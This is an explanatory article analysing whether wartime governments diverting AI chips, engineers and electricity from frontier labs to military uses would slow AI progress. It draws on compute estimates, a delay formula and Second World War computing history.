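# Wartime diversion of AI compute and engineers from frontier scaling to military use

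## What frontier AI development consumes and what armed forces use AI for

Wartime diversion of AI compute is the transfer, during a major war, of computing capacity, staff or electricity from building more capable AI models to military tasks. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve their models largely by using ever more computing power for training and research, a practice called frontier scaling. Armed forces use AI to search satellite images, pick targets, plan operations and break into computer networks. Some of that work runs on the same kinds of chips in the same kinds of data centers, and in a few cases on the same companies' models. Whether frontier scaling and military AI would compete for resources in a war depends partly on how much each consumes and where.

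### Chips, training and inference

Modern AI runs on specialised processors that do vast numbers of multiplications in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs a rival chip called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Because each generation is faster than the last, analysts convert them all into one unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, defines this unit as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, which can perform about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. The industry calls processing capacity "compute", whether it is counted in chips, operations or chip-hours.

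An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the search for good values for them. Chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, adjust the numbers slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat. Thousands of chips share the work on a single model and have to exchange results at every step, so they sit together on very fast networks, in a group called a training cluster. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach only 15 to 35% of their peak speed in the main phase of training. Much of the lost speed comes from waiting for memory and for other chips.

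Their method for pricing a run starts with the chip-hours it needs, which equal its total operations divided by the product of peak speed per chip, utilisation and 3,600 seconds. For example, a run of 10^25 operations on H100s at 25% utilisation needs about 11 million chip-hours. That would take a cluster of 10,000 chips about 47 days. A cluster of 100,000 would take less than five days if it worked as efficiently, which it might not in practice. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu used, the run would cost between $17 million and $34 million.

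Inference is running a finished model to get answers from it. The model reads and writes tokens, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) described as small units of text, code or images. In English, a token is roughly three quarters of a word. One answer occupies only a small group of chips for seconds or minutes, so a company can spread inference over many buildings. Training and inference overlap. Developers usually finish a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Most of the chip time at this stage goes to producing the attempts, which is inference.

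### Where a laboratory's compute goes

A developer uses compute for experiments, for the final training run that produces the model it releases, and for serving customers. The experiments include smaller trial runs, generating synthetic training data, basic research, and training models that are never released.

Final training runs are the best-known part of frontier AI development, but they take a small share of its compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs for released models. They derived shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, from the companies' stock-market prospectuses. The MiniMax figure depends on a guess about the cost of one model, Hailuo 02, and the share falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. All three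 percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the operations performed.

The split of compute spending between research and customers changes considerably from year to year. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put OpenAI's 2024 inference spending at $1.8 billion, well below its research and development spending. By 2025 the two were roughly equal, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic has moved the other way, toward research. Epoch AI, again using press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60:40 split. The most recent figures come from the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows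 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of the year, free access for at most another 7%, and training, research and internal use for at least 66%.

Internal use of AI models is inference, but it is recorded as research in the accounts. Anthropic's staff use its Claude models for their own work all day, and by the company's count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026.

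Nobody outside the labs knows how they divide their compute in 2026 among final training runs, experiments and internal use, and customers. Denain and Wu put final runs at 10 to 23% of research compute. Applying that range to Anthropic's research share gives a rough estimate that final runs take 6 to 15% of all compute, experiments and internal use a little over half, and customers (paying or not) about a third. The same calculation for OpenAI in 2025 gives 5 to 11% for final runs and about half for customers. These are averages over months, and a final run may fill a company's best cluster entirely while it is under way.

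A laboratory can change how it splits its compute between customers and experiments. Anthropic told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more of it than the company has. If a government took a fifth of a laboratory's chips, the laboratory would still decide how much of the loss fell on customers and how much on experiments. Frontier scaling would slow much more if most of the loss fell on experiments.

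### The scale in late 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the five best-equipped laboratories used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, are wide for the companies that share a fleet with a larger parent:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
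| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's fleet had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at that date, up from 0.2 GW two years before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Both companies rent most of this hardware, chiefly from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government seeking chips would often have to deal with the hardware's owner rather than the AI company.

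A government diverting compute to military use would also find many chips outside the laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. The rest rank posts and advertisements on social networks, run freely available models, and serve ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use much more of the total within a few years, which would reduce the share outside the laboratories.

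Single sites have grown just as fast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI runs around Memphis, Tennessee, followed at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing equipment. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, while average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity.

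The order changes when sites are ranked by computing capacity, with Colossus 2 first. It had about 1.11 million H100-equivalents in early November, according to ixbt.com's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian news report that relied on Epoch AI's data. It has fewer physical chips, because a current Nvidia chip does the work of two or more H100s. Musk claimed 550,000 working GPUs as of 25 September, in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. The largest sites outside the United States can be far smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

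A site of this size is seldom a single training cluster. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that Colossus 2 consists of several buildings in two states, and that Musk has assigned one of the two newest to training and the other to inference. SpaceXAI also rents out capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. The figures will soon be out of date, because the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

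Frontier AI development needs few people relative to its hardware. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, after growing roughly 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about 2,000 a year earlier, when Anthropic was already releasing frontier models. Designing, training and testing such a model therefore takes at most about 2,000 people, and probably far fewer, since the total includes sales staff and lawyers.

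### What armed forces use AI for

The best-documented American example is Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon and that American forces used in the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes each of its functions, which cover much of what armed forces want from AI. Nearly all of them run inference on already trained models.

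The most basic military use of AI is sorting what sensors collect. Cameras on drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's pictures. An image-recognition model first draws boxes around vehicles or people, and an analyst then confirms or rejects each label. These models are generally much smaller than the language models behind chatbots and need far fewer chips. Armed forces also use large language models to help transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls and messages, and the computing required rises with every page processed.

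Targeting software then combines the labelled images with radar, intercepts, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. An algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons for a given strike and ranks them by time, distance and fuel, and a human operator orders the attack. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. Anthropic, the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, did not announce that step until November 2024, so most of the labour saving must have come from shared data and modest image models, which need little of the compute that laboratories compete for. An unnamed official cited by CSIS credited language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, but this is one insider's estimate and covers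 only speed.

Armed forces use language models most in planning. Staff officers ask them in ordinary English what an enemy may intend, request draft courses of action, and have them look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections. Language models also help with paperwork, such as deciding which intelligence an ally may see. Logistics (forecasting demand for fuel and spare parts, and routing convoys) relies heavily on older statistical and scheduling methods that can run on ordinary servers.

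Finding and exploiting software flaws is the military use closest to frontier AI, because a model that writes programs well can also look for mistakes in them. An AI agent, which is a model working in a loop with software tools, reads a program, guesses where it might fail, writes an attack, tries it on a copy and uses the result to guess again. Each round consumes tokens, and an operator can run thousands of loops at once against different targets. Extra chips probably allow more additional work here than in any other military use, and the most capable models have the clearest advantage.

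All of these run mainly in data centres, though a forward headquarters may keep some image recognition on its own servers. A drone has to recognise and follow its target using onboard hardware, because jamming can cut the radio link to its operator. It does this with a small vision model on a chip that draws a few watts. Training that model takes a modest amount of data-centre time, and updating it when the enemy changes its camouflage takes a little more, but guiding the drone in flight takes none. A surveillance drone that streams video home for labelling does use data-centre compute for as long as it stays in the air.

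## The argument that war would slow frontier AI by diverting its resources

A government at war might take chips from AI laboratories and give them to its armed forces. The claim that this would slow the most advanced AI appears in a 2023 forecasting essay, as one line in a list of ways war could hold the technology back. Later writers have said much about war and AI but very little about diversion.

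### Where the claim comes from

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy held on the future of AI. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they called transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They split this outcome into ten steps, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the ten to get 0.4%. One step was that no war would delay such AI past 2043.

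Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list nine ways that war could delay AI progress. Most concern destruction or lost trade: fighting could wreck data centres, power plants, chip factories or the factories' specialised suppliers, halt shipping, shrink the market for chips and frighten investors. Only two concern resources that survive the fighting. Armies could draft the industry's workers, and "war efforts can redirect compute and semiconductors toward the war effort". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not estimate how much compute governments would redirect, or for how long. They did think that, because AI experts cluster around San Francisco and London, losing thousands of them to death, the draft or evacuation could set progress back by years.

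They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of a delay caused by war, and so a 70% chance of no such delay. The 40% is a judgement based on other people's forecasts, from which they arrived at roughly 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised the total because they expected AI progress to make war more likely.

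Most of the 30% therefore comes from Taiwan, where the company TSMC made all the advanced AI chips at the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even a bloodless Chinese takeover would stop the factories, since they depend on constant supplies of materials, spare parts and software from abroad. Moving production to Samsung, Intel or TSMC's plants elsewhere would take years, because those plants would have no spare capacity and engineers would have to adapt each chip design to a new manufacturing process. If the three-to-one ratio between their two starting forecasts carries over, Taiwan accounts for about 22 of the 30 percentage points. The rest covers other wars and every other kind of damage, including bombed cities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't say how much of that remainder comes from diversion, or how much diversion a Taiwan war would add, so the 70% figure is very weak evidence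 that diversion would matter.

The figure also depends heavily on the deadline. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a critic objected that the 70% reflected one consideration that lengthens the expected wait, rather than the probability of a separate event, and that a fair list would also include considerations that shorten it. The authors replied that they were estimating the chance that war would not push AGI past 2043, and that most wars would not. They expected AGI, if it came in time, to come in the last few years of the period, when a short delay would be enough to miss the deadline. In the essay, they advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to cut the war estimate substantially.

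Later forum posts about a Taiwan war also concentrate on chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes two estimates of the damage. In one, other manufacturers need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and in the other, world output of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The post mainly argues that China might attack before leaders on either side take advanced AI seriously. When it appeared, users of the prediction site Manifold gave an invasion about a 22% chance by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post does not connect this timing to diversion, but leaders who see frontier AI as an ordinary industry have little reason to spare it. If they came to see it as a weapon during the war, the post predicts secret crash programmes and attacks on chip factories and data centres.

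*AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, published during the Iran war, imagines a war over Taiwan alongside the fighting in Ukraine and Iran, with economic warfare that bursts the American AI investment bubble. Its commenters add a collapse in trade between the United States and China and attacks on both countries' power grids. None of them mentions a government taking over working chips.

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates an invasion that leaves each country with only its own chip factories, which cuts the flow of new chips to American AI companies 12- to 18-fold. The US government may respond by giving the leading laboratory its rivals' compute, which multiplies the leader's stock by 2.5. The leader's compute otherwise grows 3.4-fold a year in the simulation, so pooling equals about nine months of ordinary growth. The numbers are one forum user's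 assumptions, but the possibility that a government would move chips towards the frontier is a serious problem for the diversion argument.

A few people have guessed whether a Taiwan war would speed up AI overall. One participant in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gave perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely, and a higher chance if the war started by about 2030. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a play-money market on whether military research spending would outweigh the loss of chips, stood at 18% in December 2025. It had attracted very few bets, so that figure reflects little more than the views of a handful of people.

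### What counts as diversion

A wartime government diverts an existing, working resource when the war causes it to go to a military task instead of to frontier scaling, where it would otherwise have gone in the same period. The resource may be chips, staff or electricity. A laboratory need not have owned it, so new chips count if a manufacturer ships them to an air force instead of a laboratory.

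Diversion means moving usable resources from AI laboratories to military use. It excludes bombed data centres, chips that a Taiwanese factory never makes, and clusters that a laboratory cancels because its investors have withdrawn. Electricity that a grid operator moves from a laboratory to a shell factory is diverted, while electricity that it moves to a hospital is civilian rationing. All these losses can slow AI and would probably occur together in a war, but they differ in how they can be reversed or prevented. A government can return diverted chips the day the war ends, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. A government can also prevent diversion by exempting the laboratories, but an exemption would not replace chips from Taiwan.

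The second condition, about what would have happened without the war, is the hardest to check. Suppose a laboratory has finished its most capable model, and a cyber command wants thousands of copies of it to search for flaws in an enemy's networks. The task is military and the chips work, but whether this is diversion depends on what those chips would otherwise have been doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between AI developers, divides a developer's compute among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. Cyber operations would be a fourth use. If the laboratory makes room by turning away paying customers, research continues at the same speed and no compute has been diverted from frontier scaling. If it cancels experiments, the chips that would have run them have been diverted. Cutting safety research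 would also free some chips, but the harm would not show up in the speed of progress.

Some of the operations might also help research, because each attack succeeds or fails and a laboratory could use the results for reinforcement learning. In that case, only the chip time that adds nothing to the next model is diverted. A government might even pay for another training run to get a better hacking model, and those chips would still be doing frontier scaling. Outsiders would have trouble telling these cases apart, since laboratories do not publish how they divide their compute from month to month. The practical test would be to compare research compute before and after the military work starts, allowing for the growth the laboratory had planned.

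### The premises

The full argument needs six premises, most of which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders left unstated.

1. War rewards projects that pay off quickly. A commander who expects the fighting to end within a year gains little from a model that will be ready in two. The argument needs frontier scaling to have a long payoff horizon, which is the time between starting a project and first using it in the war. That is doubtful if each new model is useful to the military within months of its release.
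2. Military demand for compute is large. It must exceed what a government can get from the many AI chips outside the leading laboratories.
3. Training clusters can do the work. The chips can run military models, but the buildings and networks around them may not be secure enough for secret data.
4. The state can compel the owners to cooperate. It could issue a priority order, which puts its own orders ahead of other customers', or an allocation order, which divides a scarce good among users. Laboratories that sell willingly would make compulsion unnecessary.
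5. Staff and electricity move too. If they stay, a laboratory can recover some of its lost speed by using its remaining chips better.
6. Leaders grant frontier AI no exemption. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the case that whoever leads in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. A government that agreed would probably make frontier scaling a protected programme and shield it from competing claims.

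The argument can still hold if some of these assumptions are false. A military draft or a power shortage could slow research even if no chips were diverted. But if military demand is small, the government's legal power to divert resources hardly matters.

The premises are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. Leaders who think the next model will arrive in time to affect the war will doubt that quick projects deserve the chips and will also favour an exemption, which would undermine both the first and last premises. Similarly, a laboratory that already has large military contracts will probably have secure facilities, which make its clusters easier to use for military work and reduce the need for legal force.

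### How long a delay diversion would cause

If all the premises hold, the size of the delay depends on how much compute the government withholds and how fast compute is growing. Suppose that research compute grows G-fold each year, and the government withholds a constant share d of it. The laboratory is left with (1 − d) times what it would have had. Because compute was rising, there was an earlier date when the laboratory would have had that same amount without any interference. If T is the number of years between the two dates, growth over T years must make up exactly for the lost share:

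G^T = 1 / (1 − d), and therefore T = −ln(1 − d) / ln G

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about every five months, so a laboratory that loses half of it runs five months late. The delay rises slowly at first and steeply as the share approaches everything:

| Yearly growth in compute (G) | 10% withheld | 50% withheld | 90% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 24 days | 5 months | 17 months |
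| 4-fold | 28 days | 6 months | 20 months |
| 3.4-fold | 31 days | 7 months | 23 months |

Fourfold growth is probably the best of these for late 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of limits on AI development, assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold a year. The available measurements are roughly consistent with this. The power capacity of OpenAI's fleet grew about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its computing capacity must have grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from a one-year delay and reaches the same relationship. In its scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the research path of an undelayed one with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which is a quarter as much. This matches the formula, in which withholding three quarters of compute at fourfold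 growth causes a delay of exactly one year.

The formula's eventual delay of six months holds even though research speed rises less than in proportion to compute. Both papers assume that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed, so withholding half the chips would slow research by about 29%. But the same assumption means that each year's growth in compute doubles research speed instead of quadrupling it. The smaller slowdown and the slower growth cancel out.

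The formula leaves out the time the delay takes to build up. The laboratory keeps what it has already learned when the government takes the chips, so it falls behind gradually. If research had been growing at the assumed rate for years before the war, losing half its chips would leave the laboratory a little under three months behind after one year and about four months behind after two, approaching a limit of six months. If the government returned the chips after one year, the lag would shrink to about 40 days a year later, because the laboratory's growing fleet would soon do far more research than it had missed. A short war would therefore cause a much shorter delay than those in the table.

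The delay also depends on how the laboratory divides the loss, which the formula does not account for. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability research takes half of all compute, safety research 5% and customers the rest. Suppose a government takes a fifth of the laboratory's total. At fourfold growth, the eventual delay is about two months if the laboratory spreads the loss evenly, more than four months if capability research absorbs all of it, and zero if customers do. Seizing the cluster running the final training of a new model would delay that release, but experiments could continue on other clusters.

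The formula also treats staff and electricity as unchanged and leaves out the weeks engineers might lose moving work between sites. It describes only one laboratory, but the frontier depends on whichever laboratory is ahead. If Washington diverted compute from one American company, another might overtake it, and a Chinese rival might gain ground on all the American companies.

The same delay can also matter more at some stages than at others. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a scale of capability that ends where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second about three, because better models speed up research. A six-month delay would make a modest difference early in that period, but near the end it would be longer than the whole second half. These timings rest on an assumption about how strongly AI speeds up its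 own development, which nobody has yet measured well.

The argument's largest omission is probably the growth rate of compute. Diverting a constant share of compute leaves the growth rate unchanged, so a laboratory stays a fixed amount of time behind. Losing chip supply lowers the growth rate, so the laboratory falls further behind every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the longest task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. In one illustrative forecast, slower compute growth delays AI's completion of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. The model assumes that AI cannot quickly improve its own software without more chips.

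Lost supply would also make diversion much more harmful. The formula gives the time a laboratory needs to rebuild its chip fleet to its prewar size. With fourfold annual growth, a laboratory that loses half its compute recovers in six months. If the flow of new chips fell 12- to 18-fold, as in the forum simulation of a Taiwan invasion, a fleet that had been growing 3.4-fold a year would grow by only about 13 to 20% in the next year. At 20% a year, recovering from the same loss would take nearly four years. A government would also be most tempted to take chips from the laboratories then, since it could not buy new ones.

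## Why war favours projects that pay off before it ends

The diversion argument's first premise is that war rewards quick projects, because nobody knows how long a war will last and a weapon finished after it ends cannot help win it.

### The value of a project when the end date is unknown

Suppose that a project would have a military effect E if it were ready today, and that its payoff horizon is t months. Its expected value is E multiplied by the chance that the war is still on after t months. The simplest assumption is that the war has the same chance of ending in every month it reaches, however long it has already lasted. If leaders expect it to last another L months on average, the value V is

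V = E × e^(−t/L)

where e is about 2.718. Take a war with an expected length of 12 months. A 2-month project, such as adapting an existing model to a new kind of drone footage, keeps 85% of its value. A 24-month project keeps 14%, so it would have to be about six times as effective to deserve the same resources. The comparison is the same for a tool that helps a little every month. With a constant chance of ending, a war that survives to the launch date has, on average, another 12 months to run, whenever that date falls.

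The result depends heavily on how long leaders expect to fight:

| Expected length of war | 2-month project keeps | 6-month project keeps | 24-month project keeps | Advantage the 24-month project needs over the 2-month one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72% | 37% | 2% | 39 times |
| 12 months | 85% | 61% | 14% | 6.3 times |
| 36 months | 95% | 85% | 51% | 1.8 times |
| 60 months | 97% | 90% | 67% | 1.4 times |

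The weakest assumption is that results are worthless after the war. Suppose instead that a project finished after the war keeps half its value, because the country still has rivals to deter. In the 12-month war, the quick project is worth 92% of its full effect and the slow one 57%, so the slow one needs to be only 1.6 times as effective to match it. A general planning the next offensive may reasonably ignore the postwar years, but a head of government who expects a long rivalry with a third country probably would not. The choice of project therefore depends partly on who allocates the chips.

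Assuming a constant chance that the war will end is also too simple. Leaders may not know whether they are in a short war, lasting 4 months on average, or a long one, lasting 20. If they think the two equally likely, the average is still 12 months, but the 2-month project keeps 76% of its value and the 24-month project keeps 15%. The slow project then has to be worth about five times as much as the fast one to be the better choice, instead of about six times.

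The formula also assumes that the project doesn't affect how long the war lasts. A weapon powerful enough to end the war has a very large E, which is roughly why the United States kept paying for the atomic bomb. The formula also assumes that t is known, although ambitious projects tend to run late.

### Electronic computers in the Second World War

Electronic computers are a good test of this reasoning. When the Second World War began, engineers in several countries were trying to build them. The machines had obvious military uses but needed years of work.

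John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, and his student Clifford Berry built one of the earliest electronic computers, a machine to solve systems of up to 30 linear equations. Ceruzzi (1983), in *Faster, Faster*, reports that everything worked except the device that wrote numbers on cards and read them back. Berry left at the end of June 1942 for a job at an engineering company in Pasadena (IEEE Computer Society, *Clifford Edward Berry*), and Atanasoff moved to the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory the same year (IEEE Computer Society, *John Vincent Atanasoff*). *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017), a history of the period's machines, reports that both men abandoned the computer for war work.

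The Atanasoff–Berry case is weak evidence for the calculation, because nobody seems to have compared the machine's eventual value with that of other work before the staff left. The loss may also have been small, since Ceruzzi judges that the computer was never reliable enough for routine use.

German officials rejected an electronic computer partly because it would take too long to build. Helmut Schreyer, an electrical engineer in Berlin, designed circuits from vacuum tubes, which switch many times faster than the telephone relays his friend Konrad Zuse was using to build the first working program-controlled computer. In 1942 Schreyer proposed a full-scale machine with about 1,500 tubes to the German Army Command. According to Ceruzzi's *Computers in Germany*, he knew it would take two or three years. The authorities expected the war to be over by then and did not want to fund anything that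 would not directly help the fighting.

Their forecast was wrong, because the war in Europe lasted until May 1945. A machine that took two years to build would have had between 4 and 16 months of fighting left to serve in, although one that took three would have come at the very end or too late. Besides lacking money, Schreyer never managed to assemble a qualified team, and he completed only a test model of about 150 tubes, which bombing damaged in late 1943.

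Zuse's own wartime work shows the same preference for quick results within a single aircraft company, Henschel. He built a small relay computer for Henschel's guided bomb that ran one fixed calculation. It used about 100 measurements of each cheaply made wing to work out how far the bomb would stray, so that workers could adjust the wing and rudder. The machine replaced 30 to 35 women with desk calculators, and Germany used the bomb against Allied ships from 1943. But Zuse's general-purpose computer, the Z4, had too low a priority rating for an official allocation of materials, according to Goldstrasz and Pantle's *Computers During World War Two*. Zuse had to get most of the materials illegally and hire skilled workers by the day or the hour. The Z4 went into regular use only in 1950, in Zurich.

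The US Army needed firing tables, which tell gunners what angle to set for each range, and a mechanical analyser took about 15 minutes to calculate one shell's path. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania offered to build an electronic machine, ENIAC, by September 1944 for $150,000. It eventually did the calculation in 20 seconds. George Stibitz, a computer designer who advised the government's National Defense Research Committee, thought ENIAC would take far too long to be useful in the war, but the Army signed a contract in June 1943.

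The Army then tried to keep the wait for a payoff short. According to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), Lieutenant Colonel Paul Gillon, who was responsible for the project, rejected a promising new memory technology for ENIAC. He insisted on proven counting circuits, although they stored less, and obtained a separate contract for a later machine, EDVAC, that would use the new memory. The Army thus paid for both a quick version and a better one. The formula leaves out this option because it compares projects that cannot both go ahead.

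Stibitz was right about the timing. ENIAC took 29 months instead of the planned 15 and was fully working only in November 1945, three months after Japan surrendered. Its cost had grown to $486,804. If the Army had expected in June 1943 that the fighting would last another two years, a 15-month project would have kept 54% of its value and a 29-month one only 30%. Planners who take an engineer's schedule at face value will therefore overrate long projects.

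ENIAC was still useful. Physicists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb, used it to test whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and had a result by February 1946. *Computers in Germany* says that by the time the machine was finished, hardly anyone cared that it was late, because there were other jobs for it. An American official in 1943 who counted only its wartime uses would have badly undervalued it.

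Codebreaking gave governments a more immediate reason to pay for electronics. Flamm's *Military Roots* identifies it as the first use that justified large public spending on electronic computing. In early 1942 the German navy changed its Enigma cipher machine, and a task that had taken British codebreakers a day now took a month. This made the British willing to pay for experiments with unproven electronic methods, although these had not produced a solution by the end of the year. Later in the war, Britain built and used Colossus, an electronic machine for breaking German codes. An urgent need can therefore make a government more willing to take technical risks if success would help soon.

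### Germany's order to stop long-term development

Germany also made a short horizon a general rule. On 3 February 1940 Hermann Göring, acting for Hitler, ordered an end to military research that would not be finished that year or shortly afterwards, according to von Kroge's *War Stop Research*, part of a history of the radar company GEMA.

Scientists later blamed such orders for Germany's lag in centimetre-wave radar. At shorter wavelengths, an antenna of the same size makes a narrower beam, so a radar small enough for an aircraft can pick out finer detail. German researchers had started early. According to DLR, Germany's aerospace centre, the institute, one of its forerunners, ran a 5 cm radio link over 250 km in 1939 and measured 6 cm echoes from a model aircraft in 1940.

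In May 1945 Allied officers questioned Professor Scherzer, the scientific head of Germany's high-frequency research office. According to *Interrogation of Prof. Scherzer of the BHF* (Friend, Maddison and colleagues, 1945), he said that centimetre-wave work continued until 1941, when the authorities, confident of victory, closed every project that would take more than a year. That is a year after Göring's order, so he may have been describing a later instruction or misremembering.

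In February 1943 the Germans recovered a British 10 cm radar from a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam. German engineers decided to copy it, at first in a batch of six and later 20. According to the radar-history periodical CAVMAG (2010), a new design would have taken at least a year under the best conditions, and the Germans needed sets within months.

The stop orders probably contributed to the lag but were not its whole cause, and how much they contributed is unclear. GEMA's managers ignored the 1940 order and started new projects. Weapons and Warfare, a popular military-history site and so a weaker source, says Telefunken, a leading electronics company, closed its centimetre-wave laboratory in November 1942 because German radar scientists thought work on such short wavelengths would be enormously expensive and produce little of use. If so, the laboratory stayed open for almost three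 years after the 1940 order and closed because of a technical misjudgement.

The policy would have been a mistake even if every official had applied it sensibly. The war in Europe lasted another 63 months after February 1940, so a 24-month radar project started then would have been ready with more than three years of fighting left. The formula is reliable only if the estimate of L is accurate, and governments that expect to win quickly are likely to set L too low.

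### How soon frontier AI pays off

Building superintelligence is a long project, but leading laboratories now release new models every few months, so frontier scaling produces benefits along the way. The time until each model is useful in a war is the time left until its release plus the time armed forces need to put it to work.

American policy aims to put new AI models into military use soon after their release. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, ordered its chief digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also made rapid updating a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The memorandum set up seven flagship projects, including AI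 agents for battle management and simulations for developing tactics, with first demonstrations due within six months and progress reports every month. It gives no evidence that the department can meet these targets.

The Cipher Brief (2026), a national-security news site, argued instead that armed forces need years to absorb AI and turn it into an advantage in battle. It concluded that a lead of a few months in model quality, roughly what American companies have over Chinese ones, means almost nothing militarily. Fielding time greatly affects the calculation. Suppose a laboratory is three months from finishing a model and the war has an expected length of 12 months. The model keeps 72% of its value if fielding takes 30 days, but only 11% if it takes two years.

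How soon frontier scaling pays off for an army may depend on whether the army already has a working AI system. One that has never used a language model in planning has to connect it to classified data, train staff and decide who answers for mistakes, which could easily take years. An army that already has a working system may only have to replace one model with another. The Pentagon is trying to make such replacements easy by requiring suppliers to build systems from interchangeable parts. If it succeeds, frontier scaling will pay off quickly in those systems and slowly everywhere else.

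Projects within a laboratory also differ in how soon they pay off. A final training run that is weeks from completion pays off about as soon as most military software projects. Experiments for a model two generations away might take a year or more to pay off, and a new data centre can take longer still. A government that strictly favoured projects likely to pay off before the war ends would spare the final run, which uses only a small share of a laboratory's compute, and take chips from the longer-term experiments. The next model would be released on time, but later ones would be delayed.

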